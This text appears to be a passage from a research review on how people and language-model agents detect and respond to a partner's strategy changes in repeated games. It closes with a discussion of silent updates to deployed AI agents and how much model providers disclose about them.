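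Minimising policy regret does not protect an agent from extortion. The best constant action against a fixed extorter is to cooperate, so the agent gives in. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) extends policy regret to games with hidden information, but still compares the agent with the best fixed policy against a partner whose way of reacting never changes. Committing to refuse extortion makes sense only if the partner's way of reacting might change.

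### Influence that helps both players

An agent that adapts to its partner can be exploited, but the partner can also lead it out of a bad outcome. In the stag hunt, a player who always hunts stag will eventually bring any no-regret learner to do the same, because hunting hare then earns the learner 1 less than hunting stag each time. The player has to accept some failed hunts at the start, but both end up with 4. In Garcia Segura and colleagues' experiment, 90% of the runs with two ordinary learners ended with both hunting hare, while all the runs with a shaper ended with both hunting stag.

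Even deception can help both sides. In a prisoner's dilemma described by Gan and colleagues, the first player commits to an action and the second responds. If the second player has always behaved as though it liked mutual cooperation best, the first can safely commit to cooperating. Both then lose 1 instead of 2, provided the second player keeps up the pretence.

Hilbe and colleagues' generous programs, like their extortionate ones, relied on people adapting to them. Students who played against the generous programs cooperated in 53% of the first ten rounds and 76% of the last ten, and these programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. Weis and colleagues' in-context learners were open to extortion, which also helped them cooperate.

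Whether an agent benefits from being influenced by its partner, the shaper, depends largely on what the shaper wants. Garcia Segura and colleagues used the same training method in two versions of the prisoner's dilemma. When they raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, the other agent's average score rose from 0.10 to 2.86, although its own payoff for each outcome had not changed.

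## How people respond when a partner changes strategy

In Hilbe and colleagues' experiment, the extortionate programs that students played against never changed strategy. In other experiments, a program or an assistant posing as a player changed strategy partway through a repeated game, and participants had to notice the change and decide how to respond.

People's choices often don't show whether they noticed that a partner changed strategy. Suppose a partner in the prisoner's dilemma has always defected and now always cooperates. A player who hasn't noticed will keep defecting, but a player who has noticed may do the same, because defecting earns more against an unconditional cooperator. If the partner has switched to tit-for-tat instead, a player who notices has a good reason to cooperate.

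### Reformed sinners and lapsed saints

Psychologists ran many of these experiments in the 1960s, and O'Grady (1970), in *Attribution of Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, reviews them. Bixenstine and Wilson (1963) had 80 people play 200 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a simulated partner, which cooperated at the following rates:

| Rounds | 48 participants | 32 participants |
|---|---|---|
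| 1–40 | 95% | 5% |
| 41–60 | 50% | 50% |
| 61–140 | 5% | 95% |
| 141–160 | 50% | 50% |
| 161–200 | 95% | 5% |

Both schedules contain about 100 cooperative moves, so they differ only in the order of the moves. People usually answered a cooperative move with cooperation if their partner had started out defecting, and with defection if their partner had started out cooperating.

This suggests that early defection makes later cooperation more welcome, but experience with the game could also explain part of the difference. People with the initially cooperative partner saw 38 of its cooperative moves in the first 40 rounds, when they were new to the game, while the others saw most of their partner's cooperative moves after round 60.

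In Harford and Solomon's (1967) 30-round prisoner's dilemma, the partner followed one of two strategies. The "reformed sinner" defected for three rounds, cooperated for three and then played tit-for-tat. The "lapsed saint" cooperated for three rounds and then played tit-for-tat. The only difference was the sinner's three opening defections, yet the sinner drew more cooperation. Harford and Solomon thought the two strategies gave different impressions of the partner's character, but O'Grady notes that they presented no evidence of this. In a 1969 study, they found that the reformed sinner built trust more effectively with students than with patients who had schizophrenia.

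Despite its name, the lapsed saint never defects against a player who cooperates, so a player who always cooperated would see no change in its behaviour. The comparison therefore shows that a bad start can help a reciprocating partner, but not that defection followed by cooperation works better than cooperation followed by defection.

Other experiments from the period suggest that the order matters less. Bixenstine, Potash and Wilson (1963) had 48 people play 30 rounds with a partner that cooperated either 83% or 17% of the time. For the next 60 rounds, the partner matched the player's moves 83% of the time. The opening made no significant difference to cooperation. In Sermat (1967), the partner always cooperated or always defected for 30 rounds and then reciprocated for 200. Cooperation rose over those 200 rounds after either opening, but not in a control group whose partner had reciprocated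 from the start. Perhaps any spell of unresponsive play makes reciprocity easier to notice.

### Early and late betrayals

A partner can also cooperate, betray the player briefly and then return to cooperation. Komorita and Mechling (1967) tested this with 32 women and 32 men, telling them to maximise the pair's joint gain. The simulated partner defected twice in a row after either four or ten cooperative moves. They also varied how much a player could gain by defecting and how much a betrayed player lost. People took longest to return to cooperation when the betrayal came after four moves and both the possible gain and the loss were high. Komorita and Mechling suggested that after only four moves the players had not yet formed a firm impression of their partner as cooperative.

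*Getting Off on the Wrong Foot* (Lount, Zhong and colleagues, 2008) compared more timings of defection. In the first experiment, 138 students played a prisoner's dilemma against a program that they believed was another participant. The program either defected twice at one of three points or did not defect at all. It then cooperated for 30 rounds whatever the student did. After 20 of those rounds, the researchers announced that ten remained.

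| Rounds in which the program defected | Students' cooperation in the last ten rounds | Trustworthiness rating, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 6.28 |
| 1 and 2 | 69% | 4.57 |
| 6 and 7 | 77% | 5.19 |
| 11 and 12 | 92% | 5.07 |

An immediate betrayal did the most lasting damage, though apparently only to some students. This group cooperated 69% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points. That is close to the maximum possible for that average, 46 points, so most of these students must have cooperated either nearly always or hardly ever. Students who were betrayed late cooperated as much as those who were never betrayed, but they rated the program as less trustworthy, so they evidently remembered the betrayal and chose to cooperate anyway.

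*Effect of relationship experience on trust recovery following a breach* (2013) likewise reports that trust recovers more easily after a longer relationship. These results seem to contradict Harford and Solomon's, in which a bad start helped. The difference may be due to what the partner did afterwards. Harford and Solomon's partner switched to tit-for-tat, so anyone who kept defecting soon met defection in return, whereas students could exploit Lount and colleagues' program for 30 rounds. Some of the students' continued defection may therefore have been opportunism, although their low ratings suggest that distrust played a part.

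Expectations may matter too. Lount and colleagues had their students read a tutorial on the benefits of cooperation before the game, which probably made an immediate defection more shocking. *When Trust Backfires*, which compares people in the United States and Japan, reports that those with low initial trust were more likely to keep cooperating after an early defection. The reformed sinner's advantage therefore does not always hold, and the later experiments give more reason to avoid early defection than to try it.

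### Recovery after lies

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who fully trusts the partner may still defect to earn more. The trust game better separates trust from this temptation. In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) gave each of 262 participants $6 a round to keep or pass to a partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner decided how much to return, so participants gained by passing only if the partner returned more than $6.

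The partner followed a script, returning nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the next five. It also lied to half the participants. Before round 1, it sent them a note promising to return $12, and before round 2 it sent another that said, "I'll really return $12 this time." Before round 3, some participants received a promise to return $9 every round, an apology, or both.

The table gives the estimated effect of each kind of message on the share of participants who passed, in percentage points. Each row compares participants who received that message with similar participants who did not.

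| Message | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies before rounds 1 and 2 | 0 | −15 | −30 | −36 |
| Promise, without earlier lies | +58 | +35 | +15 | +7 |
| Promise, after lies | +7 | +12 | +11 | +10 |
| Apology, without earlier lies | +6 | +7 | +4 | +2 |

If the partner had not lied, trust recovered after several rounds of good behavior. A promise sped up the recovery but made little difference by round 6, when the partner's actions had provided the same information. Lies did not reduce passing in round 3, when trust was already low, but they slowed the recovery and made a later promise almost ineffective at first.

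The apology had no significant effect. It contained neither an explanation nor an offer to make up for the loss, so a fuller apology might have worked better. The groups also differed slightly before the messages were sent. In round 2, participants who would later receive only a promise passed 13 percentage points more often than those who would receive nothing, and those who would later receive only an apology passed 10 points less often. These differences could be due to chance, but the 58-point effect of the promise is much too large for that.

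Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust "never fully recovers" after deception. This goes further than their data, because participants saw only four rounds of good behaviour before the final decision, and the long-term estimate comes from extending a fitted curve. The lies raised the share of people who passed in round 2 by 35 points, so deceived participants also lost money more often.

Lying may even have paid in the short run, but the paper's figures conflict. According to its table of earnings, a partner who lied would have been about $1.70 ahead of an equally selfish but silent one after six rounds. According to its text, the liar would have been about $3 behind. In both sets of figures, the liar earned less than the silent partner after they began returning money.

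### Noticing without responding

The 1960s experiments contain some evidence that people noticed changes they did not act on. In a study by Swingle and Coady (1967), which O'Grady describes, a partner that had always cooperated or always defected for 50 rounds switched to a new rate of cooperation. Participants' average cooperation stayed low, but their choices became more variable, possibly because they were testing the partner.

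In another of Sermat's experiments, the partner defected for 50 rounds and then cooperated for 20. Some participants heard that the partner could change strategy at any time, and others heard that it had committed to a strategy in advance. All saw the same moves, but those who believed the partner could change strategy cooperated more in the last 20 rounds. This makes sense if people cooperate partly to influence their partner, since a committed partner can't reward cooperation or punish defection.

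How people feel about a partner can also affect whether they adjust. Swingle and Gillis (1968) found that high-school students adjusted to a sudden change of strategy by a friend but not by someone they disliked. Students who disliked their partner settled into defection early and kept defecting. They may have noticed the change and refused to respond, or they may have stopped paying attention. Asking them to predict the partner's next move would have helped distinguish these explanations.

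Rock-paper-scissors is a cleaner test of whether people notice a change in strategy, because the game is purely competitive and a player who spots a bias has every reason to exploit it. *Sequential Decisions* draws on an experiment in which healthy people and people with brain damage played 600 rounds against a computer. The computer chose at random for the first 200 rounds, played rock half the time for the next 200, and played paper 80% of the time for the last 200. The participants received no warning.

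No group showed any sign of learning the computer's strategy in the first 400 rounds. There was nothing to learn in the first 200, but the computer then favoured rock, which players could have exploited. If it divided its other moves evenly, a player who always chose paper would have won half the rounds and lost a quarter. A CUSUM detector built for this bias, with the threshold of 7 used earlier, would have detected it in about 120 rounds and the later move to paper in only about ten. People therefore missed a change that could have been detected from the data, at least by an observer who knew what to look for.

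### Learning how changeable a partner is

A person who has noticed one change should expect more, and so should give recent evidence more weight. Diaconescu, Mathys and colleagues (2014) tested whether people do this in *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning*, using a game that builds on a 2008 task by Behrens and colleagues. Sixteen pairs of men played 192 rounds with money at stake. One man in each pair, the player, predicted whether a lottery would come out blue or green. A pie chart showed him the true odds, which were never better than 75 to 25. The other man, the adviser, received a hint that was right 80% of the time and held up a blue or green card.

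The adviser's incentives changed with the player's score. The player gained a point for each correct prediction, lost one for each mistake, and earned a bonus if he finished above 65 points. But the adviser earned his largest bonus if the player finished between 35 and 50, and a smaller one if the player finished between 95 and 110. The adviser therefore had reason to help at first, then to mislead the player once the score reached 35. If the score rose past 50 anyway, he had reason to help again until it reached 95. The player knew that the adviser's intentions might change, but not when or why.

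A simple learner would correct its estimate of the adviser's accuracy by the same fraction of every error. The hierarchical model that Diaconescu and colleagues tested varies the size of the correction. Let p be the probability that the learner gives to good advice, and write it as p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), so that m can take any value. After advice that proves right (x = 1) or wrong (x = 0), the update is

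m ← m + σ(x − p), with 1/σ = 1/(σ_old + v) + p(1 − p)

Here σ is the learner's uncertainty about m and also acts as the learning rate. The *volatility* v is how much the learner expects m to vary between rounds. A higher v makes the learner less certain that its old estimate of m still holds, so σ rises and the next observation counts for more. The learner also estimates v, raising it when its predictions have been worse than expected.

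Suppose the learner thinks the adviser is right 80% of the time, and σ_old is 0.5. If the adviser seems steady, with v = 0.1, then σ is 0.55 and one piece of bad advice lowers the estimate to 72%. If the adviser seems changeable, with v = 2, then σ is 1.79 and the same bad advice lowers it to 49%.

Diaconescu and colleagues fitted 12 models to the players' choices. A model that tracked volatility explained the choices best, ahead of models with a fixed learning rate or without a changing estimate of volatility. It also predicted the players' ratings of how helpful their advisers were and the advisers' own accounts of their strategies. This supports the model because the researchers hadn't used either to fit it. But the study had only 16 players, all young men, and comparing models doesn't show whether the best one fits well.

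Each model had one part for how players updated their beliefs and another for how they turned those beliefs into choices, which separates noticing a change from responding to it. Volatility affected both parts. Given the same estimate of the adviser's accuracy, players followed it less consistently and chose more randomly when they thought his intentions were changeable than when they thought they were stable.

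*Neural Dynamics of Social Cognition* distinguishes a changeable adviser, who moves from mostly honest to mostly misleading advice, from an unreliable one, who is honest 60% of the time throughout. Both produce surprises, but a learner should learn faster only when the adviser is changeable. A learner that mistakes unreliability for change will overreact to every piece of bad advice.

### Scripted partners, known endings and machines

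Scripting the partner's behaviour lets researchers give every participant the same change at the same time, but it can make trust look too easy to recover. Schweitzer and colleagues told participants what the partner would have returned even when they had kept their money, and the researchers acknowledge that their design favours recovery. Outside such an experiment, someone who stops trusting a partner may never find out that the partner has reformed, which is the shadowing problem again.

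Scripted partners can also make participants suspicious. O'Grady reports that this happened in Dolbear and Love (1966) when a partner defected 13 times in a row and then always cooperated. In pilot work for the 1963 study of 48 people, constant kindness made players doubt that their partner was real. Most of the older studies reported little suspicion or did not mention checking for it.

People may respond differently when they think their partner is a machine. In one of O'Grady's experiments, men cooperated more when they believed their partner was human than when they believed it was a machine. *Facing the Grim Truth* tells participants that they are playing against robots that use GRIM. This avoids deception and removes uncertainty about the partner's strategy, but a study of unannounced switches needs to preserve that uncertainty.

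People tend to cooperate less in a round they know is the last, even when their partner has never defected. Lount and colleagues treated cooperation in the final round as the clearest sign of trust, but defection in that round may reflect self-interest as much as distrust, because it pays more even for a player who is sure that the partner will cooperate. Cooperation fell to 62% in the final round among students whose partner had never defected, compared with 53% after an immediate betrayal and 49% after a late one. These differences were not statistically significant. In the trust game, passing also fell sharply once the researchers announced the last round. That drop is easier to interpret as distrust, because the partner no longer stood to gain in later rounds by returning anything.

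The financial stakes in these studies were modest. Schweitzer and colleagues paid each participant for one randomly chosen round. Lount and colleagues gave everyone a $10 fee and paid only a few randomly chosen students for five rounds. No large recent experiment appears to have tested an unannounced change of strategy in a repeated prisoner's dilemma while paying participants for every round.

Real partners avoid the problems of a script but give the researcher less control. In *Building and Rebuilding Trust with Promises and Apologies*, Schniter and Sheremeta (2012) let participants make and break their own promises, then announced an unexpected second game and let them send a message before playing it. People who break promises may also differ from those who keep them in other ways, such as how they word an apology, which makes it harder to tell which difference affects their partner's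 trust. Diaconescu and colleagues' advisers also chose when to mislead, so players may have faced different sequences of changes.

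## How language-model agents respond when a partner changes strategy

Like the people in these experiments, a language model playing the same games has to work out from its partner's moves that the partner's strategy has changed. Researchers usually put the payoffs, the moves so far and a request for the next action into one prompt. After the model names an action, they add the result to the history and ask again. The model's weights stay fixed, unlike those of the small model that learned to shape its partner, so any response to a switch is in-context adaptation.

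The prompt doesn't mark the switch, and the amount of history it includes affects how visible the switch is. Suppose a partner cooperates for 25 rounds and then always defects. Five rounds later, its cooperation rate is still 83% over the full history but only 50% over the last ten rounds. After ten rounds of defection, a ten-round history no longer contains any evidence that the partner ever cooperated.

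### One switch, ten people

Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, ran one of the few direct tests of how language models respond when a partner changes strategy. They entered language models, which the main text does not name, in a prisoner's dilemma tournament with 240 classical strategies and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Games lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round, and every pairing ran with 20 random seeds. In the switch test, one classical strategy replaced another partway through a game. Ten people also played against a fixed strategy, a switching one and the best-performing model.

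| Player and partner | Rounds to recover | Cooperation after the switch | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, switching partner | 3.7 ± 0.6 | 66.8% | 4.01 |
| People, switching partner | 5.4 ± 1.1 | 62.3% | 3.76 |
| Model, fixed partner | 2.1 ± 0.4 | 81.4% | 4.25 |
| People, fixed partner | 3.2 ± 0.8 | 78.5% | 4.12 |

According to these figures, the model adapted faster than people did. But the paper's introduction states that the models adapted "slower than human players" and mentions a difference of 24.5 rounds, which doesn't fit recovery times of 3.7 and 5.4. The discussion also states that people cooperated more than the model after the switch, while the table shows that they cooperated less.

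The payoffs are also hard to explain. A player who cooperates in a share c of rounds can average at most 3c + 5(1 − c) = 5 − 2c, even if its partner never defects. That limit is 3.66 for the model with a switching partner, yet the table lists 4.01. The two columns might cover different rounds, but the fixed-partner rows also exceed the limit, and they list a recovery time after a switch even though those partners never switched.

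Even if the recovery times are right, they are weak evidence that models adapt faster than people. Singh and colleagues do not say what their ± values represent. If these are standard errors, the gap of 1.7 rounds is about 1.4 times its standard error, so chance could easily account for it. Singh and colleagues also chose the model because it did well in the tournament, while the people were ordinary volunteers.

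### What should count as recovery

Singh and colleagues judge recovery partly by whether cooperation returns to its level before the partner changed strategy. When a cooperative partner started defecting, the models' cooperation rate fell by about 20% and then slowly rose again. Singh and colleagues treat this rise as adaptation, but against a partner that always defects, cooperating earns a payoff of 0 while defecting earns 1.

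Consider three players who had always cooperated before such a switch, and their next 25 rounds:

| Response to the switch | Points earned | Return to earlier cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps cooperating | 0 | immediate |
| Cooperates for two rounds, defects for five, then cooperates again | 5 | after seven rounds |
| Cooperates for two rounds, then always defects | 23 | never |

The measure ranks them in reverse order of their earnings. It would make more sense if the partner's new strategy rewarded cooperation.

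A better measure compares the player's earnings with what it could have earned, as the post-switch regret in *Epistemic Social Learning* does. *SafeAdapt-Poker* (2026) also uses payoffs, counting the hands until a poker agent begins a sustained run of outperforming a reference strategy. Sessions in which the agent never recovers stay in the analysis as incomplete observations, because excluding them would make recovery look faster than it was. When an opponent created a false impression and then switched strategy, the study's own agent recovered in 11.9 hands on average, compared with 22.5 and 41.7 for two other methods.

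### Forgiving one defection

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4, text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B in ten-round games. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player scored 8 if both cooperated and 5 if both defected, while a lone defector scored 10 and its partner 0. One scripted partner defected in the first round and then always cooperated.

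After its partner defected, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again, and rewording the prompt made little difference. By contrast, students who were betrayed at the start of Lount and colleagues' experiment still cooperated in 69% of the last ten rounds.

GPT-4 may have kept defecting because defecting against an unconditional cooperator earns 10 points instead of 8, rather than to retaliate for its partner's defection. When the researchers told it in advance that the partner would defect only once, it defected in every round, so its behaviour doesn't show that it had missed the partner's return to cooperation. When they told it instead that players sometimes make mistakes, it started cooperating again.

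Language models can also start a breakdown in cooperation by testing each other. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) describes a 30-round game between two models that could not exchange messages. They cooperated until one defected in round 6 to "probe the opponent's strategy". Each then copied the other's last move, so they took turns defecting, as two tit-for-tat players do after one defects by mistake. By round 20, both had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and they defected until the end. In another game, where the models could exchange messages, both defected in rounds 16 and 17 but returned to cooperation together in round 18. These are single games, chosen as illustrations.

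### Changing horizons and populations

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) varied how long partners could expect to play together. Their tournaments mixed classical strategies with gpt-3.5-turbo and gemini-1.5-flash, or with the more advanced gpt-4o-mini and gemini-2.5-flash. One tournament added claude-3-haiku. Over five phases, successful strategies gained copies and weak ones died out.

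Each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round. With the usual payoffs, cooperation is the best response to tit-for-tat only if the chance of another round is at least 2/3, so a player should cooperate with it in the first two cases but not the third. In these three cases, gemini-2.5-flash cooperated in 85%, 77% and 2% of its moves, respectively. gpt-4o-mini cooperated in 88%, 87% and 96%, and died out in the shortest matches.

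Gemini-2.5-flash could adjust to a shorter horizon, but the prompt stated the probability, so the model did not have to infer any change. The changing population also did not test whether models can detect a change, because each model saw only its current match and could not compare its partners with those of earlier phases.

One tournament brought back a random player in each phase. In that tournament, gemini-2.5-flash cooperated 11% of the time after rounds in which only its partner had defected, compared with 3% in the ordinary tournament. The figures for gpt-4o-mini were 23% and 16%. Payne and Alloui-Cros attribute the extra forgiveness to noise from the random players. But random players filled six places over the five phases in both tournaments, so they were no more common in the first. Other differences in the mix of partners could explain the result, and so could chance, since each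 tournament ran only once.

The differences between models were much larger. In the tournament with all three companies' models, claude-3-haiku cooperated after such a defection 63% of the time, gpt-4o-mini 47% and gemini-2.5-flash 9%.

### Told that the partner will change

In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) told some models that their partner would keep changing. They tested five small open models: Falcon 7B Instruct, Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Phi Mini MoE Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. Each played 100 rounds with one partner and 100 rounds with supposedly shuffled partners.

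A player who meets a stranger every round has less reason to cooperate, because the stranger won't be there to reciprocate. In an earlier human experiment with the same payoffs, people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with shuffled ones. No model showed a comparable drop. With shuffled partners instead of a fixed one, Gemma's cooperation fell from 93% to 88%, Phi's rose from 28% to 50%, and Qwen still always cooperated.

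However, the shuffled condition changed three things at once: the model was told that its partners would change, it lost the history of a particular partner, and the agent it played had no memory. Each result also comes from a single 100-round run. Qwen's results show especially little about how it responds to defection, because its total of 300 points in each condition means that its partner also cooperated in every round.

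Most of these models are now old. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) tests the newer gpt-5.2, claude-haiku-4-5 and deepseek-v3.2 alongside gemini-2.5-flash, but pairs them only with fixed strategies or copies of themselves. No published switch test appears to cover models released in late 2026, so it is unclear whether they share GPT-4's habits.

### Failing to notice or failing to act

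A model that keeps its old response after its partner changes strategy may have failed to detect the change, or may have detected it without acting on it. Akata and colleagues separated these possibilities in a game where two players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. A player earned 10 if both chose its favourite, 7 if both chose the partner's favourite and 0 if they chose differently.

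One scripted partner alternated between the options. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, for an average payoff of 5 a round. Alternating in step with the partner would have yielded 8.5. Yet when the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict the partner's next move, its predictions were correct from round 5 onwards. GPT-4 coordinated better when it had to predict the partner's move before choosing its own.

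Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found a similar gap in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In one set of games, the partner chose between two actions with fixed probabilities. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to estimate those probabilities from each model's internal activity just before it chose an action. The probes were more accurate than the answers the models gave when asked about their partner.

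The models made poor use of this information. In about 95% of games, the best response to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model did. Llama achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random choice. Part of the problem was a bias towards whichever action was labelled A.

The models also had trouble updating their beliefs. When they had to tell two types of partner apart, Llama's internal estimates at first changed by about as much as Bayes' rule requires, but later changed too little. This could make an agent slower to recognize that its partner has switched strategy late in the interaction. For example, an agent that gave new evidence only half its proper weight would need twice as many defections to outweigh the same run of earlier cooperation.

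Sobotka and colleagues did not test partners that switched strategy. In their main experiments, the models answered immediately, without written reasoning. With the newer GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between beliefs and actions largely closed in games with two actions but reappeared in games with three.

Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B play 250 prisoner's dilemmas of 30 rounds, each with a fixed partner. After every sentence of the model's reasoning, they measured its current belief about the partner's type and the action it currently favoured. The belief tended to settle before the choice of action, so an early mistake about the partner could affect that choice.

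In almost half the rounds with a tit-for-tat partner, the model had misidentified the partner's strategy by the end of its reasoning. In 95% of those cases, it had identified the strategy correctly earlier but then changed its answer. As mutual defections accumulated, it increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a strategy that always defects. It also expressed less doubt as the game went on, whether or not it was right.

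The prompt contributed to this mistake because it included only the last ten rounds. After ten rounds of mutual defection, tit-for-tat and permanent defection leave identical records, so the language model can tell them apart only by cooperating and seeing how the partner responds. Better reasoning about the record cannot solve this, which is another case of the shadowing problem. *Epistemic Social Learning* proves a related result, that one model of behaviour may predict current play better than another and still lead to worse results after a switch.

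### When reasoning agents reach equilibrium

Kang (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*. Kang proves that agents eventually come close to equilibrium play in an infinitely repeated game if each agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, draws one possible partner strategy from those beliefs and plays the best response to it. The result extends Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to agents that choose by sampling instead of always maximising their expected payoff.

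The proof applies only when every player can see all actions, and it excludes some games, such as rock-paper-scissors. As in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, each agent's initial beliefs must also give some weight to its partner's true behaviour. Sobotka and colleagues' results cast doubt on whether unaided models update their beliefs well enough for the proof to apply to them.

A partner that plans from the start to switch in round 50 can satisfy these conditions. But the theorem doesn't cover a switch that the agent had ruled out, as might happen if a company replaced the model behind the partner. It also gives no limit on how long reaching equilibrium takes, so equilibrium isn't guaranteed within the few dozen rounds after a switch in the experiments.

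As with the original theorem, the equilibrium need not be cooperative. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that only predicts and responds to its partner's next move will defect. To sustain cooperation, an agent has to compare plans over many rounds. Kang tested both kinds of agent with Qwen 3.5-27B, which played copies of itself in five games, and the results matched the theory. But the successful agent followed a procedure built for the sampling and planning, so its success does not show that the model would do the same unaided.

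### Agents that revise written notes

Some agents keep written notes about their opponent between games. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Player to Master*, trained one language model to write such notes for another, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, whose weights stayed fixed. They tested the notes in six-round games of rock-paper-scissors, scored as rounds won minus rounds lost. Over five games with the same opponent, the player averaged 3.28 with the notes and 0.43 without them. It averaged only 0.02 when it read the full record of earlier games instead. The notes could hurt the player if the opponent changed strategy, because a counter to one pattern can lose to another.

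An agent's notes are harder to evaluate when every player is revising its notes. Suppose four bidders each value an item at a random amount between 0 and 100, and the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. If all of them bid 90% of their value, each earns 2.0 on average. A bidder that cuts its bids to 75% would earn 2.9 if its rivals kept bidding 90%. But if the rivals also cut their bids to 75%, it earns 5.0 and may attribute the whole gain to its own revision.

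Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness*, designed OASE to avoid this mistake. Each agent has a list of written strategies, which it revises as follows:

1. A language model proposes several changes to the list.
2. The system simulates the old list and each proposed list against the same archived rivals, with the same random events.
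3. It adopts a new list only if the estimated gain passes a threshold. If several qualify, it also favours lists that differ from those of the other agents.

OASE did better than a method based on Reflexion, in which an agent revises its strategy by reflecting on its own results. In the auction, an agent could still gain an average of 0.010 by changing its bids with OASE, compared with 0.049 with the Reflexion-based method. In a market where firms chose how much to produce, OASE ended somewhat closer to equilibrium (a distance of 0.065 against 0.077). OASE also made far fewer revisions in both settings.

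OASE needs copies of its rivals' written strategies, which a real competitor would be unlikely to share. Its archive of rivals' past versions could also slow its response to an abrupt switch. Suppose it tests revisions equally against a rival's last five versions, and one revision gains 2 points against the new strategy but loses 1 against the old one. That revision would lower the average score until at least two of the five versions used the new strategy.

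## Silent updates to deployed AI agents

A company can replace the model behind an AI agent between one message and the next, while the agent keeps its name, memory and place in a negotiation. Its partners then face an unannounced change of policy that they did not cause. Many firms build agents on a language model accessed through a provider's API, an interface that lets software send text to the model and receive a reply. The agent's policy can therefore change when the provider changes the model or when the firm changes anything it has built around the model.

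In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) use the term *silent update* for an undisclosed change that significantly alters how a deployed AI system behaves towards its users. A company can change an agent's policy by deploying new weights, but also by rewriting the *system prompt* (standing instructions that the model reads before every conversation), routing some requests to a cheaper model, adding or removing tools, or adjusting the filters that block unsafe output.

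### A late delivery

Suppose two furniture makers' purchasing agents buy for each other. Each week firm A's agent buys timber in bulk and sends half to firm B, and B's agent does the same with metal fittings. Carriers deliver 5% of shipments late, and the recipient can't tell a late shipment from a withheld one. A's agent plays tit-for-tat, so it withholds its next shipment whenever B's fails to arrive on time. B's agent is more forgiving and withholds only after two misses in a row.

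This arrangement lasts about 1,100 weeks on average before an unlucky run of late shipments leaves both agents withholding for good. Then an update makes B's agent withhold after a single miss. Both agents now play tit-for-tat, and the average falls to about 30 weeks. The first late shipment starts a cycle of alternating retaliation, and a second late shipment during that cycle ends the exchange.

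A change to any layer of the system could cause this. A new model might be less patient, or the system prompt might gain an instruction to guard against unreliable suppliers. B's agent might lose the tracking tool that showed the timber was on its way. A fraud filter might start to block shipments to any firm that has missed one. In every case B's agent would keep its name and, as long as all shipments arrived on time, behave exactly as before.

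### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that offer their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Their Silent Updates Scorecard distinguishes a *snapshot*, which is one fixed version of a model, from an *alias*, a name the provider can point to a newer snapshot at any time.

| Practice | Providers, out of nine |
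|---|---|
| Offer versioned or dated identifiers | 9 |
| Publish numerical safety results | 7 |
| Document identifiers that customers can pin to one snapshot | 5 |
| Publish which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Name the evaluated snapshot by an identifier that customers can call | 1 |
| Let outsiders match a served model to its evaluation | 0 |

The API may return a dated identifier with each reply, but the customer must trust the provider that the identifier is accurate. The identifier also doesn't specify the filters and system prompt in use.

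DeepSeek kept the alias deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months. These updates were not silent by the paper's definition, because DeepSeek recorded them in its public release notes. But the notes would help a firm negotiating with an agent built on deepseek-chat only if the firm knew which model the agent used.

One researcher scored all the providers, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the providers independently. They relied on public documents and ordinary API access, so a zero means they found no public mechanism, though the provider may keep better records internally. The scorecard measures disclosure, not how often behaviour changes.

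*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives some idea of how often silent updates happen. The researchers sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints (a model as served by one provider) for more than four months and tracked each model's next-token probabilities. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. When they asked about these, one provider, Nebius AI, replied that it made changes regularly but could not share details. The method is sensitive enough that it may detect changes too small to affect any decision, so some of the 37 may not matter to a partner.

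Developers notice some silent updates. Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build software-engineering agents and surveyed 80 more for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026). Interviewees reported that a provider's update could make their system better or worse even when their own code, prompts and tools had stayed the same. They also said that some safeguards they had built around an older model's weaknesses then became obstacles. These accounts are recollections, without before-and-after measurements.

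### One identifier, opposite results

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reports an apparent silent update to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. In the experiment, another model answered questions using one of eleven prompting strategies. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a fixed strategy, and the answering model then used winning strategies more often. Liu measured how much practice on text tasks changed the strategies the answering model later favoured for visual tasks, with 0 meaning no effect.

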